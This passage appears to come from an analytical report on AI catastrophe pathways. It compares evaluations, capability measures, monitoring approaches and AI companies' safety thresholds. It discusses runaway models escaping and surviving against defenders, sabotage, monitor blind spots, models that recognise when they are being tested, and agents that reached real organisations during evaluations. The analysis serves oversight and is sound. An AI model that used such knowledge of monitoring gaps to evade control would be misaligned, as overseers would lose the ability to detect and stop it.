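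Even two weeks is about 80 working hours, more than six times the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for the same model. The two measurements could both be right, because the agent can check its work against the original program throughout the project and discover most mistakes soon after making them. Cotra reached a similar conclusion from other projects, including a C compiler and the conversion of a large game to another programming language. Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on such precisely specified work, though not on METR's usual tasks.

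MirrorCode is strong evidence that agents can sustain long projects when feedback is fast. It is much weaker evidence about a runaway model, because such a model may not learn that it chose a bad supplier until its account disappears. The benchmark also requires little depth of insight, because someone has already designed the program and the agent can see what it does.

### Unsolved mathematics

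Unsolved problems are the best existing test of depth of insight because their solutions cannot have appeared in a model's training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects research problems whose solutions a program can check.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that AI can pass very hard tests of this kind, but they don't give a measure of depth comparable to the time horizon. To estimate how rare a successful attempt is, an evaluator has to know how many attempts failed. Announcements usually report successes, and companies often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost or the help people gave. A list of solved problems doesn't distinguish a problem solved in a single attempt from one solved after 100,000.

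A set of open problems also gets used up, because later models may have learned the solutions that are made public. The remaining problems are probably harder than the solved ones, so the success rate on them could fall even while models improve.

These tests are most relevant to breaking encryption, where an attacker can also check an answer easily, and less relevant to the search for a new learning algorithm.

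### Cyber ranges and replication tests

Cyber ranges require both insight and sustained autonomy to some extent. An agent has to complete many steps that depend on one another, and the hardest networks may also require it to find an unknown flaw. AISI's December result is good evidence of both abilities, although the agents faced no active defenders and did not have to keep their access.

A negative finding can quickly become outdated. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Less than three months later, AISI found two OpenAI models doing original security research. Anthropic may have been right about its own model, but a security agency that had applied the finding to AI in general would have been wrong by December.

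Replication tests such as RepliBench examine the runaway pathway more directly, but they mostly test its steps separately. They are most useful for showing which steps still block the whole sequence.

### Biology questions and laboratory trials

Question sets are the cheapest biological evaluations. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The result made it hard to argue that language models lack specialized practical knowledge.

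A question-and-answer test can't measure depth of insight, because somebody had to know each answer in order to write the question. It also doesn't measure duration of autonomy, because each answer takes minutes. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices doesn't measure a model's autonomy either, because the participants kept the work going while the model gave them advice.

Anthropic's classification comes close to separating shallow biological pathways from deep ones. Its CB-1 category covers abilities relevant to making existing chemical and biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel ones. The September system card treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic says the model still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, out of CB-2, and that these limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

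This judgment rests on substitute tests because nobody can responsibly test whether a model's new pathogen would cause a pandemic. Laboratory work on harmless proteins, like OpenAI's binding tests, can show only that some of a model's new designs work.

### Comparing the evaluations

Current evaluations do not adequately test whether a model can find deep ideas in fields where ideas are hard to check. Evaluators can ask experts to grade a proposed learning algorithm, as METR does with evaluation designs, but experts may reject a good idea or accept an attractive bad one, and training a system with the algorithm to see whether it works is slow. A model could therefore have this ability for some time before an evaluation detected it.

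No current evaluation fully tests whether an AI could survive for weeks or months while skilled people try to stop it. The closest existing test uses an automated process that removes an agent's services on a schedule. A realistic test would need defenders who investigate, share information and change their methods, and would have to run long enough for them to learn. It would be expensive, and dangerous outside an isolated network. But a network isolated enough to be safe would leave out many of the banks, customers and cloud providers that a runaway model's survival would depend on.

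In the table, "none" means that the test provides essentially no evidence about an ability, rather than that models lack it.

| Evaluation | Evidence about depth | Evidence about duration | Most relevant pathways | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Some, mixed with length | Some, mixed with depth | Automated AI research, runaway model | Few messy tasks and no opposition |
| METR's judgment tasks | Little | Little | Automated AI research, sabotage with a specific goal | No common scale for measuring progress |
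| MirrorCode | Little | Strong when feedback is fast | Automated AI research | The original program is always there to check against |
| Unsolved mathematics | Strong when there is a checker | Varies, as companies often don't disclose the length of the work | Breaking encryption | Failed attempts and costs are often unknown |
| Cyber ranges | Some on the hardest networks | Hours to days of work | Network intrusion, new software flaw | No active defenders, and little about keeping access |
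| Replication tests | Little | Mostly separate steps | Runaway model, many short-lived copies | Little testing of persistence |
| Biology question sets | None | None | Known pathogen | Knowledge without laboratory work |
| Laboratory trials with novices | None | None for the AI, as people carry out the work | Known pathogen | Few successes, and older models |
| Laboratory tests of protein designs | Some | Little | New pathogen | Binding is much easier to test than spread |
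| **No adequate test** | **Deep insight without a checker** | – | New pathogen, molecular nanotechnology, new learning algorithm | Nobody can grade the idea quickly and reliably |
| **No adequate test** | – | **Survival against active opposition** | Runaway model, many short-lived copies, rogue deployment, long network intrusion | Defenders would have to investigate and adapt for weeks or months |

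## Whether the two abilities improve together

Evaluators could use fewer tests if depth of insight and duration of autonomy both came from one general ability. A company that saw its models improve at mathematics would know that the models were also getting closer to surviving for months on rented computers, and it could use a single trend to anticipate every pathway. If the two abilities can improve separately, slow progress in one may give evaluators false reassurance about the other.

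### The case for a single ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was only a little higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories, such as coding and mathematics (0.68).

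*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from Epoch AI, uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If a few dozen benchmarks had nothing in common, each sum would account for only a few percent of the variation. Epoch's first sum accounts for about half. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, so a model with a high value is good at nearly everything, from graduate-level science questions to fixing software.

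Most models have scores on only some of the tests. Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which may make models look more alike than they are.

### Why models from different years are weak evidence

Release dates are a bigger problem. The models with a METR time horizon in Epoch's data range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. The newer model would score higher on almost any test, so scores on two tests could rise together even if the tests measured unrelated abilities.

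Suppose that two abilities have nothing to do with each other, but companies improve both by 10 points a year. Among models released on the same day, scores for each ability vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. If release dates are spread evenly over T years, they add a variance of V = 100T² / 12 to each score, and the correlation between the two abilities is

r = V / (V + 25).

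| Range of release dates | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 6 years | 0.92 |
| 2 years | 0.57 |
| 1 year | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 0.08 |

The two abilities are equally unrelated in every row. Epoch AI warns that this effect helps explain the high correlations for METR's time horizon and for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although current models do score differently on both. These two benchmarks are among the closest in the collection to measuring duration and depth, so the correlations most relevant to threat models are the least reliable.

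Even comparing models released in the same month would not settle the question. A 2025 forum post, *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, points out that METR's longer tasks also tend to need more specialized knowledge and problem-solving. The choice of tasks therefore produces some of the correlation between time horizons and performance on hard mathematics.

The two abilities' shared rise over time is still useful for rough forecasts as long as companies keep improving both, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular new model has one without the other.

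### Signs of separate abilities

Epoch's second component is much smaller than the first and only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to tests of agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated company, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest level of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, which is why the title mentions "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

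Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" reading, the abilities are separate and a developer has to work on each one, but companies pay to improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

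AI abilities have sometimes improved separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict text, yet they beat specialized systems at many language tasks.

The two readings have very different implications for abilities that few customers want, such as staying hidden in a network while defenders search it. In the deep reading, these abilities improve along with the others, but in the contingent reading they lag until somebody trains models for them, and could then improve quickly while the general trend hardly changes.

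Epoch suggests testing the readings with a benchmark for some unusual skill. If models that had never been trained on the skill still ranked in their usual order, that would support the deep reading. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual.

Epoch treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent reading. The contrast it found ended about a year later, when a Claude model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic may have trained its models specifically for mathematics, or their general ability may have caught up.

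In August 2026, researchers extended Epoch's capability index to score each model on four skills instead of one. FrontierMath helped define a skill in scientific knowledge and reasoning, while long software tasks helped define a separate agentic skill. Leading models scored above every human group on the scientific skill but only about level with skilled generalists on the agentic one. The four-skill version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-skill version.

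This is better evidence for separate abilities than Epoch's second component, but only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs identified different skills until the researchers added assumptions, for example that a new release usually improves on the one before. The data also included people, who easily solve some puzzles that AI models fail. Some of the improvement may therefore come from differences between people and models rather than among models.

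A single trend would be more convincing if people could use it to predict how long AI can work on real tasks. Naam compared time horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from the capability index with OpenAI's data on its employees' tasks. The two sets of figures were far apart, and the gap grew between June and October 2026. The employees' tasks differ from METR's in many ways, so the growing gap may reflect messy work and poor judgment as much as a limit on how long AI can work.

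### Mathematics and time horizons in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts. AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, resolved 32 of the top 100 within six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Rate per problem per year | Resolved since May 2026 | Rate per problem per year | Speed-up |
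|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% | 47 times |

AI succeeded at more than one kind of mathematics. Explicit counterexamples made up about a fifth of its results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems people resolved over the past decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up about a third of both groups.

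If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they grew about threefold over the same six months. Binder's speed-up can't be compared directly with that growth rate, because it compares AI with the historical pace of human mathematicians, not with earlier AI.

A steady improvement in one ability could also produce a sudden burst of solved problems. Mathematicians have already solved the easier problems, so many of the remaining ones may be similarly difficult. Suppose their difficulty ranges from 1,000 to 3,000 on a scale where AI's ability doubles every 3.6 months. AI would solve none of them for years, then go from none to all in less than six months. The number of solved problems would give no warning of this, and someone tracking the underlying ability would see it coming only if they knew how much ability the problems required.

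The burst also depended on when companies decided to try. Without the rumor that prompted OpenAI's run on the Millennium problems, some results might have come later, although the model's ability would have been the same.

Binder estimates that a successful attempt on one of these problems would take a mathematician at least about as long as an average paper, or 0.37 years of full-time research. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 740 hours, more than 25 times the 27-hour horizon on METR's tasks. The 27-hour horizon in software was therefore a poor guide to what AI could do in a field with an excellent checker. This doesn't mean that AI has a 740-hour horizon in mathematics, because it has solved only about a third of the top 300 problems, possibly after many attempts.

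The compute figures fit better with a common scale for both abilities. In an earlier analysis, Binder found that AI typically uses about 3 × 10^12 operations to replace one second of human work. At that rate, 740 hours would take about 8 × 10^18 operations. The nine solved problems with usable data took an average of 2.7 × 10^19 operations, at a cost of around $110 each. This operation count is higher than the human time would predict, but only by a factor of about three. The average excludes failed attempts and the Navier–Stokes run, which Binder treats as an outlier and estimates cost $2.7 million.

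### What training on checkable tasks improves

The two abilities could also rise together because companies train both with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the results, and training makes the behavior in successful attempts more likely. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, this method brought dramatic improvements in solving hard mathematics problems and in doing software work as an agent.

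A model can learn to try several approaches, test its guesses and abandon dead ends, which makes it more likely to solve hard problems it would otherwise rarely solve. The same habits help it catch mistakes in long tasks before they affect later steps, and small gains in accuracy per step let it complete much longer tasks. One training method could therefore improve both depth and duration even if they are separate abilities.

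The method works best on problems that the model can already solve occasionally. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, 10,000 attempts have a 99% chance of containing no successes. Long tasks are hard to learn from for a different reason: one score at the end of a thousand steps gives little information about which steps mattered. Intermediate tests help, as they do for agents on software projects.

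Judgment tasks lack the quick scores this training needs. Experts could immediately score a model's choice of research question, but the model would then learn to choose questions that experts like, and those don't always turn out well.

The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes an industry that builds practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. It argues that an AI that could learn on the job as people do wouldn't need these environments. This fits the contingent reading and suggests that skills without a practice environment will lag. But METR's graders saw progress in designing evaluations, a task no program can score, so some judgment must come from other sources, such as human feedback, better pretraining or skills that carry over from checkable tasks.

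If judgment continues to lag, AI will probably be able to break encryption and break into networks before it can sustain sabotage toward a specific goal for years. Trends in AI performance on mathematics or software would then be much more useful for predicting the first two abilities than the third.

### Perplexity as a measure of general ability

OpenAI has proposed a different single measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits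 on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss. A tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability p that the model assigned to each actual next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, and lower values are better. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 20% and 80%, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22) / 3, or 0.84. The perplexity is e^0.84, or about 2.3, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

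The proposal builds on *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that the intelligence of modern AI systems comes mostly from learning to predict, or compress, a huge body of data. This view is close to the deep reading. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that pace, it would enter Pachocki's range in two or three months.

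Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

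| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities "but not an upper bound". The upper bound matters more for threat models because a safety agency needs to know what a model might be able to do.

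The second drawback is that developers can easily make the loss look worse. For instance, they could change how pretraining winds down without weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

Third, a limit on pretraining could push companies toward smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. This may be less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had stronger pretraining. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing when it was being tested.

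Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models with a lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A low loss may therefore be a useful warning that a model can have deep ideas that leave little trace in its chain of thought, even though the loss misses much of what a model can do after further training.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models would still improve under a limit on perplexity. Across 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. A limit might therefore slow progress by half at most. That could still be worthwhile, but Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit made those companies put all their effort into other kinds of training.

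OpenAI's loss also fell much faster in 2026 without a similar acceleration in capability scores. METR's researchers suggest a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *gw's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, gw attributes the faster fall to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the recent pace may not last, and the estimate of two or three months is too short.

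The burst of solved mathematics problems came soon after the loss began to fall quickly, so better pretraining may help with deep ideas in particular. The timing is weak evidence for this, because OpenAI was also improving its other training and running many more agents at once.

### Training compute as a guide to capability

Training compute is easier to define than perplexity, and legislators already use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of 10^26 operations for the models they regulate most closely. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time, were trained with less than that. Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent growth in capabilities. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations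 in any one training run.

Kaplan thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. The total computing power reported for one training run includes little of this.

Since June, Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. That would cover more of today's models, but it would also become outdated. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years. The threshold also can't distinguish a model that is good at mathematics from one that can work alone for weeks, since both may have used the same computing power.

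## Where monitoring should focus

A safety agency can't infer from training compute, perplexity or a time horizon alone which pathways a new model has opened. It also has to watch for signs that a person or an AI has started on one. Its ability to notice these signs depends heavily on how many chances it gets to detect them.

### The number of chances to notice

An exposure is any occasion on which somebody could notice a dangerous activity, such as a payment, a login or a conversation that a provider's software scans. If watchers catch each exposure with probability 2%, and exposures are independent, their chance of catching at least one of n exposures is

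1 − 0.98^n.

Monitors catch an activity with one exposure 2% of the time, and an activity with 200 exposures about 98% of the time. The invented encryption case involves a single conversation, so its chance of being caught is close to 2%. The runaway model has to pay bills and open accounts for nine months, so its chance is closer to 98%.

A better detector helps most between these extremes:

| Exposures | Chance of noticing at 2% each | Chance of noticing at 4% each |
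|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 56% |
| 200 | 98% | More than 99.9% |

Doubling the detection rate from 2% to 4% per exposure still leaves defenders missing 96% of activities with only one exposure. It also makes little difference for long activities, which they would nearly always catch anyway. It helps most with activities like a network break-in that takes a few hours and gives defenders a few dozen chances to detect it.

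Reviewers also face false alarms. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations a day, and ten of them are dangerous. Software that catches half of the ten but flags one harmless conversation in 100,000 would send reviewers five real cases and about 10,000 false ones. A dangerous question about factoring large numbers would be especially hard to pick out, because mathematicians ask such questions for good reasons.

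The 98% figure depends on each exposure being an independent chance to catch the model. Suppose that the watchers' software can't recognize half of all runaway models, and has a 4% chance per exposure of catching each of the others. The average chance per exposure is still 2%, but after 200 exposures the watchers would have caught only about half of the models. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because the software still couldn't recognize the rest.

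Gaps in coverage have the same effect, because a run that nobody monitors can last for months without raising an alarm. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Observers who see different evidence, such as a bank and a cloud company, are less likely to miss the same activity than two programs reading the same logs.

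An alarm helps only if defenders still have time to act on it. Suppose the 200 exposures come one per day, the harm comes on the last day, and defenders need 100 days to respond. They have to notice something in the first 100 days, and their chance of doing so is about 87%, down from 98% over the full 200. If they need 190 days to respond, it falls to 18%. For long pathways, a faster response can therefore help more than a better detector.

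People may also notice a problem and fail to stop it. OpenAI's staff traced unusual activity to its agents in June 2026 but let the test continue. After the Bybit theft in 2025, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week, yet exchanges froze only a small fraction of the money. In the encryption case, closing the user's account an hour later is too late, because the user already has the four pages.

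### Watching for a single discovery

Monitoring should look for dangerous discoveries first inside the AI company, before staff start using a new model in their own work. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find the undisclosed weaknesses in encryption, so testing at release would have been too late.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment. Google also tests intermediate versions and sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. But the framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, so a model could help Google's own staff make a dangerous discovery before those safeguards apply.

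OpenAI restricted its model Astra before confirming the model's cyber capability rating. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. If the company had waited for confirmation, that work could have continued under weaker controls for another 25 days.

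**Access to the strongest models.** When one conversation is enough to enable a catastrophe, limiting who can have it may work better than trying to recognize it. Suppose each person with unrestricted access has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 10% if 1,000 people have access and about 0.5% if 50 do. Companies therefore need to know who is exempt from the usual safeguards and whether anyone has stolen the weights, since a thief can run the model where the company can't see it.

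Employees are a harder case. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insider misuse at its current thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that companies whose AI can automate or dramatically speed up research be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with maximal access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. It also recommends that restrictions cover the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following them alone. The stricter standard suits insight pathways better, because an employee may need only one unrestricted session.

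**Steps outside the model.** Even a brilliant pathogen design has to be physically made. Many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, some of which check both the sequence and the customer. These checks work regardless of which AI, if any, produced the design. They are most useful against known pathogens, because suppliers know which sequences to look for. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that screening software had missed some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins, and developers updated it. An entirely new design would be harder to detect.

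Cryptography has no equivalent of a DNA order, so defenders depend on whoever discovers a flaw to tell them about it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder privately warns the people who can fix a flaw before publishing it. Software researchers often allow 90 days. But a mathematical method has no single owner who can issue a fix, and nobody can replace a widely used method worldwide in 90 days. Keeping the flaw secret for longer gives defenders more time, but it also gives system owners less reason to hurry and thieves longer to steal the finding.

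The history of SHA-1, a method for producing short fingerprints of files, shows how slow replacement can be. Cryptographers published a theoretical attack in 2005, and others carried out a practical one in 2017. In 2022, NIST told US agencies to finish phasing SHA-1 out by the end of 2030. To know how much damage a sudden discovery could do, a government should therefore track which important systems still use old encryption and how long each would take to replace, which it can do without forecasting what AI will discover.

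### Watching for sustained action

An AI that has to keep acting leaves more evidence, but no single organization sees all of it.

| What to watch | What it could reveal | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Agents doing work that nobody assigned | AI companies |
| Accounts | Invented people, stolen credentials | Cloud companies, software hosts |
| Computing power | Workloads or customers that nobody can explain | AI companies, cloud companies |
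| Payments | Fraud income, or bills with no identifiable person behind them | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Incident reports | The same problem at several organizations | Governments, other companies |

Activity logs matter most before an AI leaves its developer's computers, while the developer can still shut it down. They are also the main source of evidence about sabotage and rogue deployments inside the company. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and to use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behavior by people or AI systems, and training that departs from its published principles. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) bases the case for these logs on Anthropic's own stock-market filing, which warned investors that, as AI speeds up the company's research, it may lose sight of some processes in a way that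 makes them hard for people to understand and control.

Wide coverage takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much as the model activity it covers. Acting on a concern is a greater burden because it can delay training. In August, the company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

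Once an AI has escaped, other organizations have to monitor it. A runaway model needs computing power, so cloud companies are well placed to notice it if they know who their large customers are, but they would see little of a small model spread across household devices. Banks already look for fraud and money laundering, and a model that supported itself through fraud would also leave victims who complain. Payment records would be much less useful against a model that ran entirely on stolen computing power. Accounts can reveal attempts to gain trust, such as the use of invented supporters in AISI's July test.

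Incident reports let people connect events that look minor on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that models accessed real organizations during evaluations. Someone who knew of only one case could reasonably blame a mistake by that company, but similar incidents at three companies are better evidence of a common problem.

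Reports also have to arrive in time. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a replicator's copies doubled every three days, there would be 32 times as many after 15 days. The 15-day deadline is therefore too long for stopping an accident that is still spreading, though it is reasonable for learning from a contained one.

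### What the companies' thresholds track

A safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding which AI abilities require stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The table compares the thresholds most relevant to depth and duration.

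| Company | Threshold | What has to be true of the AI | Which demand it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology, Critical | It can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production process without people | Depth in the first case, duration in the second |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Both |
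| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time taken in 2024 | Both, mixed together |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, tier 3 | It can work alone for sustained periods and evade control | Duration |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Mostly depth |
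| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It has extensive access and moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and deceive people | Some duration |
| Anthropic | Automated research | It can replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Both, mixed together |
| Google | Weapons and cyber misuse | It gives attackers enough help to cause additional severe harm | Neither directly |
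| Google | Stealth and situational awareness | It understands its situation and can get around basic oversight | Skills that long operations need |
| Google | AI research | It substantially speeds up AI progress, or can fully automate any research team's work | Both, mixed together |

OpenAI's main framework doesn't set a threshold for long autonomous work. The company treats long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as "research categories", partly because it considered the threat models too immature in 2025. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers partly fill this gap. The examples for tier 3 include gaining resources against active countermeasures, which is close to what a runaway model would have to do. But OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and no current evaluation adequately tests whether a model can gain resources this way.

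The gap for insight is different, because none of the thresholds in the table mentions discovering new mathematics. A model that found a fast way to factor large numbers might not meet OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, which concerns exploiting software flaws and carrying out attacks. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons comes closer to covering depth of insight, since it concerns whether AI can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. But an AI could match those specialists without having an idea that none of them could come up with.

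The wording is also open to dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in July on an argument over whether the Hugging Face intrusion had already shown a Critical ability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that the AI had exploited an unknown flaw, reached the internet and attacked another company. If that did not count, he argued, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. But the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives deep control over an operating system, and one intrusion can't show that a model can exploit flaws in many hardened systems. A model can also reach Critical without that ability, if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. The intrusion was at least a good reason to test for the second ability.

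*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar vagueness across the industry. The study scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The study measured what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and it predates the 2026 versions of the frameworks.

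### Anthropic's November 2026 statement

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner and Beacon Bot explain that the two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model, while the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

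Under its policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. For example, if methods and computing power together used to give a ninefold gain each year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The policy doesn't require certainty about the cause, so the company could meet the threshold despite the dispute over whether AI accounts for most of its speed-up.

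It makes sense to count expectations because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it failed to identify a past acceleration until it had already happened. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR thought the July models might have crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Crossing this threshold is an early warning, which is necessary when responding takes a long time.

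Outsiders can't check the expectation, however, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models. The company was still considering what meeting the threshold would imply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations that it won't promise to follow unless others do.

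A doubling in the pace of AI progress would probably count as the "substantial" acceleration in Google's threshold, which has no number, but it would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up that is one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement. All three thresholds measure how fast AI is improving, so crossing one gives little indication of whether the next models will have deeper ideas or work alone for longer.

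### Where to put the effort

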